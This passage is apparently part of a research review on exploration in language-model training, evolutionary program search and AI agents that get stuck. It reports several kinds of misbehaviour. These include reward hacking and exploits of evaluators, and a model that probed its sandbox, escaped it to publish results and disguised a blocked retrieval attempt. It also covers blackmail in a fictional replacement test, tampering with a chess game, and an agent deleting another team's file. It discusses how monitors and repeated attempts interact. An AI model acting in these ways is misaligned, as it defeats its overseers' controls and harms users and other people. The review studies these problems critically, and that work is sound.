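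With fresh batches, Lp-Reg reached an average of 60.2% on the 14-billion-parameter model, 2.7 points above the best competing method. On reused batches it was slightly behind the best alternatives, so part of its lead depends on fresh samples. The researchers also trained the 32-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 GPU-hours, and it remained stable. This is good evidence that the method can sustain a long run, but the comparison runs at that size lasted only about 800 steps, so the evidence that other methods can't is weaker.

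### Controlling the whole curve

Entropy can also follow a schedule, as learning rates usually do. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce Entrocraft, which schedules entropy without an entropy bonus. It relies on their proof that, for small updates, reinforcing an already likely response lowers entropy by concentrating the policy, while penalizing such a response raises entropy by freeing probability for others.

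Entrocraft compares the batch's entropy with a target range. If entropy is too low, it discards the responses with positive advantages and trains only on the failures. If entropy is too high, it discards the failures and trains on the successes. This moves entropy to the target within a few steps.

The researchers compared three schedules for the entropy target on a 4-billion-parameter model. With a fixed target of 0.5 nats, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then the model was solving most of its problems, so the steps meant to raise entropy relied on very few failures. Lowering the target gradually from about 0.65 to 0.15 nats kept training stable, and a linear decrease worked slightly better than a cosine one.

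| Training samples | Ordinary GRPO, MATH-500 | Entrocraft, MATH-500 | Ordinary GRPO, AIME 2025 | Entrocraft, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 76.9 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 200,000 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 300,000 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 9.6 | 14.8 |
| 400,000 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Ordinary training had nearly stalled by 100,000 samples, while the controlled run kept improving. Li and colleagues write that Entrocraft beat every alternative at every stage, but Clip-Cov was ahead on MATH-500 at 300,000 samples, with 79.7%, before falling to 77.5% as its entropy exploded.

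*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a different bonus and also found that exploration should decline over time. It rewarded a model for perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model's response was under its own policy. An optimizer can hack an exploration bonus like any other proxy reward, in this case by writing surprising but poor answers, so *CDE* capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward.

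The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2% on four mathematics benchmarks both without the bonus and with a constant bonus. A linear decline in the bonus gave 48.7%, a cosine decline gave 49.7%, and a bonus that stayed high and then dropped abruptly gave 50.6%. These differences are small, and the schedules ranked differently in the Entrocraft experiments, so the evidence for any particular shape is weak. The evidence for some decline is stronger because both studies found a benefit from it.

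The table below compares average accuracy with and without each method. The studies used different benchmarks, so only results in the same row can be fairly compared.

| Method | Study | Model size | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy bonus | Huang and colleagues | 32B | 48.6 | 23.3 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | Li and colleagues | 4B | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| Higher clipping limit | Huang and colleagues | 32B, reused batches | 47.3 | 51.5 |
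| Higher clipping limit | Li and colleagues | 4B | 47.2 | 47.4 |
| Adaptive coefficient | Zhang and colleagues | 8B | 46.0 | 55.4 |
| Protected tokens | Huang and colleagues | 32B, fresh batches | 48.6 | 52.5 |
| Scheduled entropy | Li and colleagues | 4B | 47.2 | 53.5 |
| Perplexity bonus, abrupt drop | Dai and colleagues | 4B | 48.2 | 50.6 |

In each of the last four comparisons, the researchers tested their own method. Even so, the results show fairly clearly that controlled randomness can restart progress on mathematics and that a fixed bonus is a poor way to supply it.

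### More exploration, the same unsafe policy

In these experiments a checker compared each answer with a known solution, so a higher score usually meant a better answer. Çağatan and Zhao tested exploration in settings where this is not true. Their grid worlds come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. The model sees the grid as text and is told which symbol represents the model and which four moves it can make. The prompt does not mention a goal, a reward or a safety rule.

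Some of the environments compute two rewards. The agent trains on the observed reward, which is a proxy, and never receives the hidden reward, which measures the true objective. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of four sizes with GRPO, using groups of four attempts of up to 50 moves each. The table gives their results for the two largest models in Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut is penalized only under supervision, and in Boat Race, which has the arrow tiles.

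| Environment | Model size | Observed, before training | Hidden, before training | Observed, after training | Hidden, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B | −50 | −56 | about +25 | about +10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −63 | −63 | about +40 | about +25 |
| Boat Race | 7B | −24 | −23 | about +22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race | 14B | −35 | −29 | about +22 | about 0 |

The 7-billion-parameter result for Absent Supervisor covers two of three runs, since the third stalled, and the 14-billion-parameter runs had not fully converged. The untrained models did very badly, and both the observed and hidden rewards rose during training, so the paper's summary overstates the failure when it says that training did not improve hidden reward. But the observed reward rose more. Its lead over the hidden reward grew from at most 6 points before training to about 15 in Absent Supervisor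 and 22 in Boat Race. In Boat Race, completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50.

The researchers then tried to get the models out of these policies. A version of GRPO that assigns credit to individual steps made no difference in Absent Supervisor. Their exploration prompt told the model to value information, visit unfamiliar areas and ask before each move whether the obvious choice was the best. It only delayed the unsafe policy in Absent Supervisor. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two also did not help.

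Entropy bonuses failed in the two ways expected from the arithmetic. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same exploits as before, and with 0.1 they produced incoherent text and received large negative rewards. The researchers did not report trying values in between, so a better coefficient may exist.

Çağatan and Zhao suggest that randomness in individual tokens is the wrong kind of exploration for this problem. To find another route, a model must commit to an unusual plan for many moves. If a detour needs five unusual moves in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, the model will complete it on average once in 100,000 attempts. Doubling each probability to 0.2, a large increase in randomness, raises the rate to only one in 3,125, and a group contains just four attempts.

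That explains why a model might miss a better route, but in Absent Supervisor finding the safe route would not be enough, because the shortcut would still score higher. The prompt and the bonus changed which behaviour the model tried, but not which behaviour scored higher.

A separate test suggests that giving a model information can help more than adding randomness. In Boat Race, an untrained 235-billion-parameter model's hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 when the researchers told it that its task was to complete laps. The improvement required no extra exploration, though this was a different and much larger model, and its reward was still well short of 50.

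### A case where forced exploration worked

In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite outcome. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite queries so that a search system would find more relevant documents. The reward was NDCG@10, which scores the relevance and order of the first ten results from 0 to 1. When they reproduced earlier methods, models learned to copy the user's query unchanged. Copying was safe because the search system already handled the original queries well and many reasonable rewrites scored lower.

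They tried two remedies. They replaced an instruction to leave good queries alone with one that encouraged new approaches, and they slightly lowered the reward whenever the output matched the input exactly.

| Training condition | NDCG@10 on HotpotQA | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep good queries unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Instruction to explore | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Instruction to explore, plus penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

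The new instruction produced the whole improvement. The explicit penalty forced a few more rewrites and slightly lowered the score, which does not support Wang and colleagues' claim that it is necessary. They acknowledge that some original queries were probably already the best available.

They describe the copying as reward hacking, but it fits the definition of a local optimum better. Copying a query received the score it deserved, without exploiting an error in the scoring, and better rewrites scored higher. Exploration could therefore succeed, because training reinforced a better rewrite once the model found one. In Absent Supervisor, the unsafe behaviour has the higher score, and further search leads back to it. Before forcing a model to explore, an operator can check which case applies by comparing the score of an example of the desired behaviour with the score of the model's current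 behaviour.

The researchers in this study also decided in advance what the model should try and what it should avoid. They wrote five rewriting strategies, such as clarifying an ambiguous name or splitting a complicated question into parts, and the model had to choose one each time. The penalty applied to a single behaviour that they had identified as useless.

### No direction and no limit

Dai and colleagues describe entropy methods as undirected, meaning that they encourage randomness without guiding the policy towards anything in particular. At any position, the entropy bonus depends only on the probabilities of the possible tokens, so it is the same whichever token the model chooses. The coding agent's bonus is 0.80γ whether it reads the documentation or rewrites a test.

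The newer methods are more selective, but none screens out harmful actions. Lp-Reg would keep test rewriting among the coding agent's protected options, because test rewriting has a probability of 0.1, far above the cutoff of 0.014. The filter separates plausible tokens from implausible ones, and a harmful action can be plausible. The adaptive coefficient gives the largest bonus to problems that the model never solves, including any broken ones where it can score only by cheating. A higher clipping limit speeds up the learning of any rare behaviour that earns a reward, including a successful cheat.

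Reducing the randomness later does not undo what the model learned from it. Suppose a bonus leads the coding agent to try rewriting tests more often, and the rewritten tests pass. The reward then reinforces rewriting tests, and the agent can keep doing it after the bonus is removed. An entropy chart might not show the change, as with the reversed policy described earlier.

None of these measures limits how far the policy can move over the course of training. The clipping limit applies only to movement since the model generated the latest batch, and it resets with each new batch. The proxy distribution in Lp-Reg comes from the current policy or the one that generated the batch, so it changes as training proceeds. Rastogi and colleagues removed the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy, partly because their policy moved far from it anyway, and the objectives for Lp-Reg and Entrocraft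 also omit it. An operator who uses these recipes to increase exploration needs to add a separate limit on where the policy can end up.

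## Widening a search over candidate solutions

Entropy methods change the model during training, whereas a search over candidate solutions leaves the model fixed and changes which earlier programs and instructions appear in its prompt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known system of this kind, and OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart.

In each iteration, the search picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs, the model writes a modified version, and an evaluator scores it before it joins the archive. A high-scoring program is likely to become a parent, so its approach can spread through the archive.

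A search over candidate solutions can explore more by picking weaker parents, asking the model for a different approach, or starting a separate population of programs. Many systems fix the amount of exploration before the run begins. OpenEvolve, for example, explores in 30% of iterations by default. A plateau trigger instead raises exploration when improvement falls below a threshold.

### How AdaEvolve responds to a stall

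*AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that sets its own exploration rate. It divides the archive into populations called islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. When the model writes a program with score f′ for an island whose best score is f*, the search computes the relative gain:

δ = max((f′ − f*)/f*, 0).

It then updates the island's improvement signal G:

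G ← ρG + (1 − ρ)δ².

G is a moving average of squared gains, and the decay factor ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it forgets. G determines the exploration intensity I, which is the probability that the next attempt on the island will explore:

I = I_min + (I_max − I_min)/(1 + √(G + ε)).

I_min is 0.1, I_max is 0.7 and ε is a tiny constant. To explore, the search picks a random program from the island and prompts the model to try a different approach. To exploit, it picks a parent from the top quarter and prompts the model to improve it.

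Two further responses require every island to stall at once. If G is at most 0.02 on every island, the search creates a new island from a randomly chosen earlier program. If G is at most 0.12 on every island, it asks a separate language model for new tactics. That model receives the problem description, the evaluator's code, the best program so far and a list of earlier tactics with their scores. It might suggest replacing a greedy rule with dynamic programming. The search then adds the tactic to its prompts and tells the model that writes the programs to implement it.

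### What the thresholds mean

The intensity is supposed to approach 0.1 when an island is making progress, but the formula makes this almost impossible. If every attempt improves the island's best score by 10%, G settles at 0.1², or 0.01, and the intensity is 0.1 + 0.6/1.1, or about 0.65. With no progress, it is 0.70.

| Gain on every attempt | G | Exploration intensity | Low enough for new tactics? | Low enough for a new island? |
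|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | No | No |
| 100% | 1 | 0.40 | No | No |

An island that gained 10% on each of 50 attempts would multiply its score by 117, yet it would still count as stalled the whole time. To avoid that, it would need steady gains above 14% per attempt under the island threshold and above 35% under the tactics threshold. For the search to explore only 30% of the time, as OpenEvolve does, the score would have to triple on every attempt. G also starts at zero, so every run counts as stalled at the start. The researchers present new tactics as the last resort, but a falling G reaches the tactics threshold of 0.12 before the island threshold of 0.02.

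One large gain can postpone the trigger. In the paper's circle-packing example, the first iteration raised the score from 0.96 to 2.44 because the starting program was poor. If ρ is 0.9, that gain lifts G to 0.24, and G takes seven more attempts on the same island to fall below 0.12. With two islands taking turns, that would be around iteration 15, when the first tactics appeared.

The rest of the published account doesn't fit the formula. On a signal-processing task, the best score rose by only 2.5% in the first ten iterations, so both triggers should have fired almost immediately. According to the paper, new tactics came only late in the run and no new island was ever created. SkyDiscover's *AdaEvolve* (2026), the developers' announcement, attributes the circle-packing run's later shift towards exploitation to a rise in G after a breakthrough. But that breakthrough was a gain of 2.7%, which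 adds at most 0.0007 to G and lowers the intensity by less than 0.02. The software probably applies additional or different rules. Under the published equations, AdaEvolve would explore about two-thirds of the time and request new tactics nearly every time it has none in use.

The rule for dividing attempts among islands has a similar weakness. The search picks the island with the highest value of

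R/V + √2 · √(ln N / n),

where R/V is the island's recent average gain as a fraction of the best score on any island, N is the total number of attempts, and n is the number on this island. The second term favours islands with few attempts, and it usually dominates because gains are small. Out of 100 attempts, an island that gained 5% every time would get about 56, and an island that gained nothing would get about 44.

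### Results and ablations

AdaEvolve still performs well. On Frontier-CS, a set of 172 open-ended computer science problems, it averaged 61.3 with 50 model calls per problem. OpenEvolve came second with 50.8, and a single call to the same model averaged 20.6. On 13 mathematical and systems problems, AdaEvolve had the best or joint best average in nearly every comparison. The paper says it won all of them, but with Gemini 3 Pro a rival search called GEPA scored higher on signal processing, 0.617 to 0.593. GEPA also matched AdaEvolve's best circle packing when given 150 calls instead of 100.

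For a search that makes 50 calls, best-of-N sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of many independent attempts, is a better baseline than a single call. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match an evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens.

The researchers also removed parts of AdaEvolve one at a time, with three runs per version.

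| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.629 | 0.718 |
| Fixed 30% exploration | 2.591 | 0.681 |
| Islands take turns | 2.618 | 0.619 |
| Two islands throughout | 2.619 | 0.551 |
| Five islands throughout | 2.589 | 0.609 |
| No new tactics | 2.521 | 0.548 |

New tactics made the largest difference on both problems. In the circle-packing example, the score stalled at 2.54 from iteration 7 to iteration 15. The second model then suggested a standard numerical optimizer, and the next program scored 2.61. Xing and colleagues saw the same jump when their stuck runs eventually used such an optimizer, so an outside suggestion can avoid a long wait for the model to produce the idea.

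But these results don't show that the timing of the tactics matters. The researchers tested a version that never received new tactics, but not one that received them from the start or at random times. The results also don't show that adapting the intensity helps, because the adaptive version explored about two-thirds of the time and the fixed version only 30% of the time. A constant rate of 0.67 might have done just as well. The full system's score of 0.718 is also suspicious, because the paper's main results give 0.718 as the best of three runs and 0.698 as the average. If the average is used instead, the benefit of adaptive intensity on signal processing is smaller than the variation between runs.

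### A trigger that switches itself off

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more clearly defined plateau trigger. Its search produces programs in generations and looks for ideas that explain why some score higher than others, such as a particular way of initializing a layout. It creates part of each generation by adding or removing one of these ideas, and the rest by starting from randomly chosen examples.

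The search enters its plateau mode when 40 programs in a row, either four generations of ten or two generations of 20, have failed to improve the best score by more than 0.01%. A language model then reads the eight best programs and names two to four properties they share. The search stops promoting ideas that depend on those properties, shows the model more varied examples, and adds a note that progress with the current combination has stalled.

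The search also explores more at random during a plateau. In a generation of ten programs, six normally come from random exploration and four from selected ideas. In the first generation of a plateau, each of those four switches to random exploration with probability 0.9, which gives an average of 9.6 random programs. The probability then drops to 0.3, for an average of 7.2. The search undoes all these changes as soon as the best score improves.

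Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason for trying programs that lack features the best ones share. If every program in the archive uses the same initialization and refinement method, we cannot tell from the scores which of the two matters. To find out, the search has to try programs that have one without the other.

The tests covered 11 mathematical problems, with 200 programs per run and three runs per setting. On every problem, the system matched or beat the average result of SCS, the simpler search it builds on. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for 11 points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, it averaged 0.0353, compared with 0.0313 for SCS. The model calls that find and label ideas do not count towards the 200 programs, so the comparison understates how much computation the system uses. More importantly,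 the paper reports no results without the plateau mode, so the improvement could come entirely from the idea-guided search that runs the rest of the time.

A search can also include scheduled reviews of its direction. In *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model classifies the strategies in the archive as effective, saturated or underexplored every ten generations, whether or not progress has stopped. The method improved the average result on four systems problems by 20.6%. No one seems to have compared scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by a plateau in the same search, so waiting for a plateau has not been shown to be better.

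### Widening or shrinking after failure

Older optimizers also respond automatically to failure, and some of them narrow the search instead of widening it. Simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi introduced in 1983, accepts a candidate that is worse by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The temperature T starts high and gradually falls, so the search accepts worse candidates less often. Some versions raise the temperature again when the search stalls. Raising it from 0.2 to 1 increases the chance of accepting a move that lowers the score by 1 from 0.7% to 37%. Random restarts widen the search by starting again from a new point with the same rules.

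When a search stalls, trust-region methods first take smaller steps. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, TuRBO, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose new points inside a box around the best point so far. With every variable scaled to run from 0 to 1, the box starts with sides of about 0.8. The sides double after three successes in a row and halve after a longer run of failures. When they fall below 1/128, which takes seven halvings if there are no successes, TuRBO abandons the box and starts a new one elsewhere.

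These methods make different assumptions about why a search fails. Annealing treats the score as reliable and assumes that worse candidates lie between the current one and a better one. TuRBO allows for errors in its statistical model, which is most accurate near points it has already tested, so it searches closer to those points. It looks elsewhere only after it has searched that neighbourhood thoroughly.

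For a search over programs, the right response therefore depends partly on the evaluator. An evaluator that checks a circle packing exactly is as reliable for a strange program as for a familiar one, so the only drawback of widening the search is the extra computing time. If the evaluator is reliable only for the kinds of program its designers expected, the reasoning behind trust regions supports taking small steps. The analogy is imperfect, because TuRBO measures the real objective at every point, which soon reveals errors in its model, while a search with a flawed evaluator has no such check.

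### The case for novelty

Lehman and Stanley argued in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that a search can do better by ignoring the score. Their novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones, measured by its average distance from its nearest neighbours. In one experiment, they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a hard maze. A conventional search, which rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, drew them into dead ends beside it and solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search rewarded robots for ending in new places and solved the maze in 39.

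How well novelty search works depends on how much there is to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to unlimited space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 40 runs, because the robots could always find somewhere new to go. The space of programs is more like the open maze, since there are unlimited different programs that do nothing useful.

Language models need some help to produce variety, because a search that relies on the model's own variation may keep returning to the same few designs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models modify small programs hundreds of times in a row and accepted every valid change, whatever its quality. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A traditional method that replaces random parts of a program did not get stuck like this.

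But more variety does not reliably produce better results. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 models on eight tasks and collected 72,000 candidates. Frequent small improvements predicted a model's final score, but the average novelty of its proposals did not. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the search stayed concentrated in one region. Results generally got worse when the researchers had a model that was worse at refining solutions write some of the candidates.

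This is good evidence against making every search as varied as possible. It is weaker evidence against a plateau trigger, because the study compared different models and did not widen the search after a stall. The successful tactic in the circle-packing example was also quite narrow, an instruction to apply one specific method to an already good layout. Asking the model for a named alternative seems more promising than asking for novelty in general.

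Broad changes also produce more broken programs. *Progress over Points* (2025) reports a search for faster ways to train a language model. The search got its best results with meta-prompting, in which a model also revises the search's instructions, but this greatly reduced the share of programs that worked.

### When the search finds a flaw in the evaluator

Evolutionary searches exploited flaws in their evaluators long before language models wrote the candidate programs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of researchers' anecdotes. In one, a system for repairing software had to fix a sorting program. The test checked only that the output was in order, so the repaired program passed by returning an empty list. In another, a program passed by deleting the file of correct answers that the test compared its output against.

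In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a language model and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users soon found that one program reported as much faster was about three times slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

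Similar failures are common in current systems:

- *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One user's search created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A separate model reviewed each experiment for known loopholes before it started, but new ones still often emerged during the search.
- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. The evaluator did not check that programs stayed within the memory limit, and one program exploited this. A second exploit appeared at iteration 1,264 of another run, so the researchers reported the best program from iteration 1,073 instead.
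- *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports programs that were supposed to plan cheap data transfers between cloud providers. Some of them located the evaluator's own functions while running, used them to score several plans and submitted the best. Genuine solutions reached about 0.010, while these typically exceeded 0.015.

None of these studies, and apparently no other published comparison, isolates how a plateau trigger affects such exploits. The closest evidence concerns the size of each change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking became significantly more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. In one case, a program for balancing work across the parts of a large model achieved an excellent score by giving 97% of them zero weight. This suggests that broader changes carry more risk, but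 the researchers did not vary when the search could make them.

There are still reasons to expect a plateau trigger to increase exploits. A search may stall because it has reached the best honest score, about 0.010 in the data-transfer example, and any large improvement after that has to come from cheating. AdaEvolve also gives the evaluator's code to the model that proposes new tactics and asks it to work out "what is *actually* rewarded or penalized". This can help the model find a legitimate method that fits the scoring, but it also points the model towards loopholes. AdaEvolve's instructions require correct solutions, and *AdaEvolve* reports no exploits, but it describes no separate check for them.

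A successful exploit would also look like an escape from the plateau. ExpEvolve would end its plateau mode and keep the program as its new best. AdaEvolve's improvement signal, G, squares each gain, so a 50% jump from 0.010 to 0.015 would raise it about 350 times as much as the genuine 2.7% breakthrough in circle packing. The search would then explore slightly less and be more likely to use the exploit as a parent.

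A direct test would run the same search in three ways against an evaluator with a known loophole: with no new tactics, with new tactics added after a stall, and with the same number added at random times. Experimenters would then use hidden tests to count the exploits in each version. If adding tactics after a stall led to more exploits than adding them at random times, the stall trigger would be responsible for the difference.

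Until someone runs such a test, an operator can check the programs that a trigger produces before they become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system that does this for every candidate. After a program passes the evaluator, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem, and the search does not build on programs the agent flags. The agent can make mistakes too, so a person should also check the largest gains after a plateau.

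## What AI agents do when they are stuck on a task

When an agent is stuck on a task, each new approach may involve running commands, changing files or sending messages. The agent's underlying model stays the same during the task, but it reads the record of each failure before its next step, which can change what the agent tries.

A persistent agent can end up breaking a rule simply because it makes more attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule. The chance that the agent breaks one at some point is 1% over 10 attempts, almost 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. The agent may also escalate, so that the chance per attempt rises as it fails. If that chance starts at 0.1% and doubles with every failure, the agent has a 72% chance of breaking a rule within 10 attempts. A cap on attempts helps in both cases, but an escalating agent needs a much lower one.

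### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it).

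In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the size of the training updates. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it tried to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, following the contest's instructions. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

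OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six record-setting entries in a row cited it. The leak did little harm and helped the contest, but OpenAI could not undo it.

In the other case, OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. The model tried to retrieve those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the attempt and tried again. It told the user that it was bypassing the scanner, and its private reasoning was consistent with this.

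OpenAI attributes these cases to persistence, but they may also reflect greater ability. The company writes that earlier models would stop at a restriction, but also that they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities". If some of them looked for vulnerabilities and failed, they were already willing to break out. The blogger thezvi argues that a model knowingly searching for a way out of its sandbox is a serious failure, whether or not it finds one.

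### Watching the whole run

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards. The old safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. A persistent agent can get past such checks by learning what they miss, or by taking steps that each look acceptable but add up to something nobody would approve.

Repeated attempts also make such checks less effective. If a check stops 99% of forbidden attempts and the agent can try again after every block, the agent has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts, and a higher chance if it learns from each block. If the first block ends the session, the chance is 1%.

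OpenAI's main change was trajectory-level monitoring, in which a separate system reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what an agent had done.

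OpenAI tested the new system by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one of those, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, its commands kept hanging, and it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. That case was low severity partly because the command happened to time out before it ran.

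OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the replay was a fairly weak test. The company did not publish catch rates, and the tasks came from failures it already knew about. The model also did not always attempt the same misbehaviour in the replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect.

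thezvi praises the pause but objects that the replay measured how often the safeguards caught bad actions, whereas a fall in the model's attempts at them would have been better news. thezvi also warns that fixing one failure after another may leave the model's motivation intact and teach it to hide its misbehaviour. A monitor can still be useful while the underlying problem remains, provided its operators do not treat a rising catch rate as proof that the model has improved.

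### What repeated failure does inside a model

The OpenAI cases do not show whether the model became more willing to break rules as it kept failing. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each one. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. From these they extracted a characteristic pattern for each emotion, called an emotion vector. Each vector's name describes the kind of text that produces the pattern, and Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

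They then gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model's first function was correct but too slow. The model then found that all the test cases shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed them but would not work on lists in general. The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed.

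A pattern that rises before cheating may not contribute to it, so the researchers also tested its effect through steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model works. Across a set of similar impossible tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

In a separate experiment, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. Steering it towards "desperate" raised that rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

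Steering also changed how the model wrote. When the researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its text filled with capitalized outbursts. When they increased the "desperate" vector, cheating rose just as much, but the reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical. An operator who reads an agent's messages for signs of strain could therefore miss the problem. Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors and checking the model's output more closely when they spike.

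The steering results are good evidence that something correlated with the "desperate" vector affects cheating in this model. They do not show how much of the cheating in unsteered runs comes from the vector's natural rise after each failure. To measure escalation directly, researchers could give the model the same task with different numbers of failed attempts already in its record and count how often it cheats on the next attempt.

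Researchers also disagree about what the vectors represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that they may track the model's situation, such as an agent running out of options, and pick up emotional language only because people describe such situations emotionally. One of its examples comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the model's genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris interprets these changes as tracking the model's shift from having no way forward to having one.

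Peiris also argues that amplifying a true "desperate" state should have produced visibly desperate text. This seems weak, because an internal cause need not appear in the wording. The stronger objection is that Anthropic found a different pattern for destructive actions in Mythos Preview, where vectors for positive emotions increased them and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Making an agent calmer might therefore reduce cheating after failure but still leave it careless when work is going well. If Peiris is right, changing the agent's situation, such as by giving it a way to stop and report, should work more reliably than changing its apparent mood.

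### From unwinnable chess to current cheating rates

In a widely cited early experiment, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program too strong for any of them to beat honestly (*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2025). The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so they could tamper with the game instead of playing it.

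OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before acting, often tried to cheat without any prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason this way, tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. An operator might tell a stalled agent something similar to make it explore.

The experiment is limited evidence about rule-breaking. The instruction was to win, and nothing in it prohibited interfering with the game, so a model could treat interference as permitted. The experiment also dates from 2025, and developers have long since replaced the models it tested.

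Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Earlier tests found large differences between models. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate of 13 models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used an exploit.

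In December, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Reward hacking included tampering with the scoring, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

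InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives these rates.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
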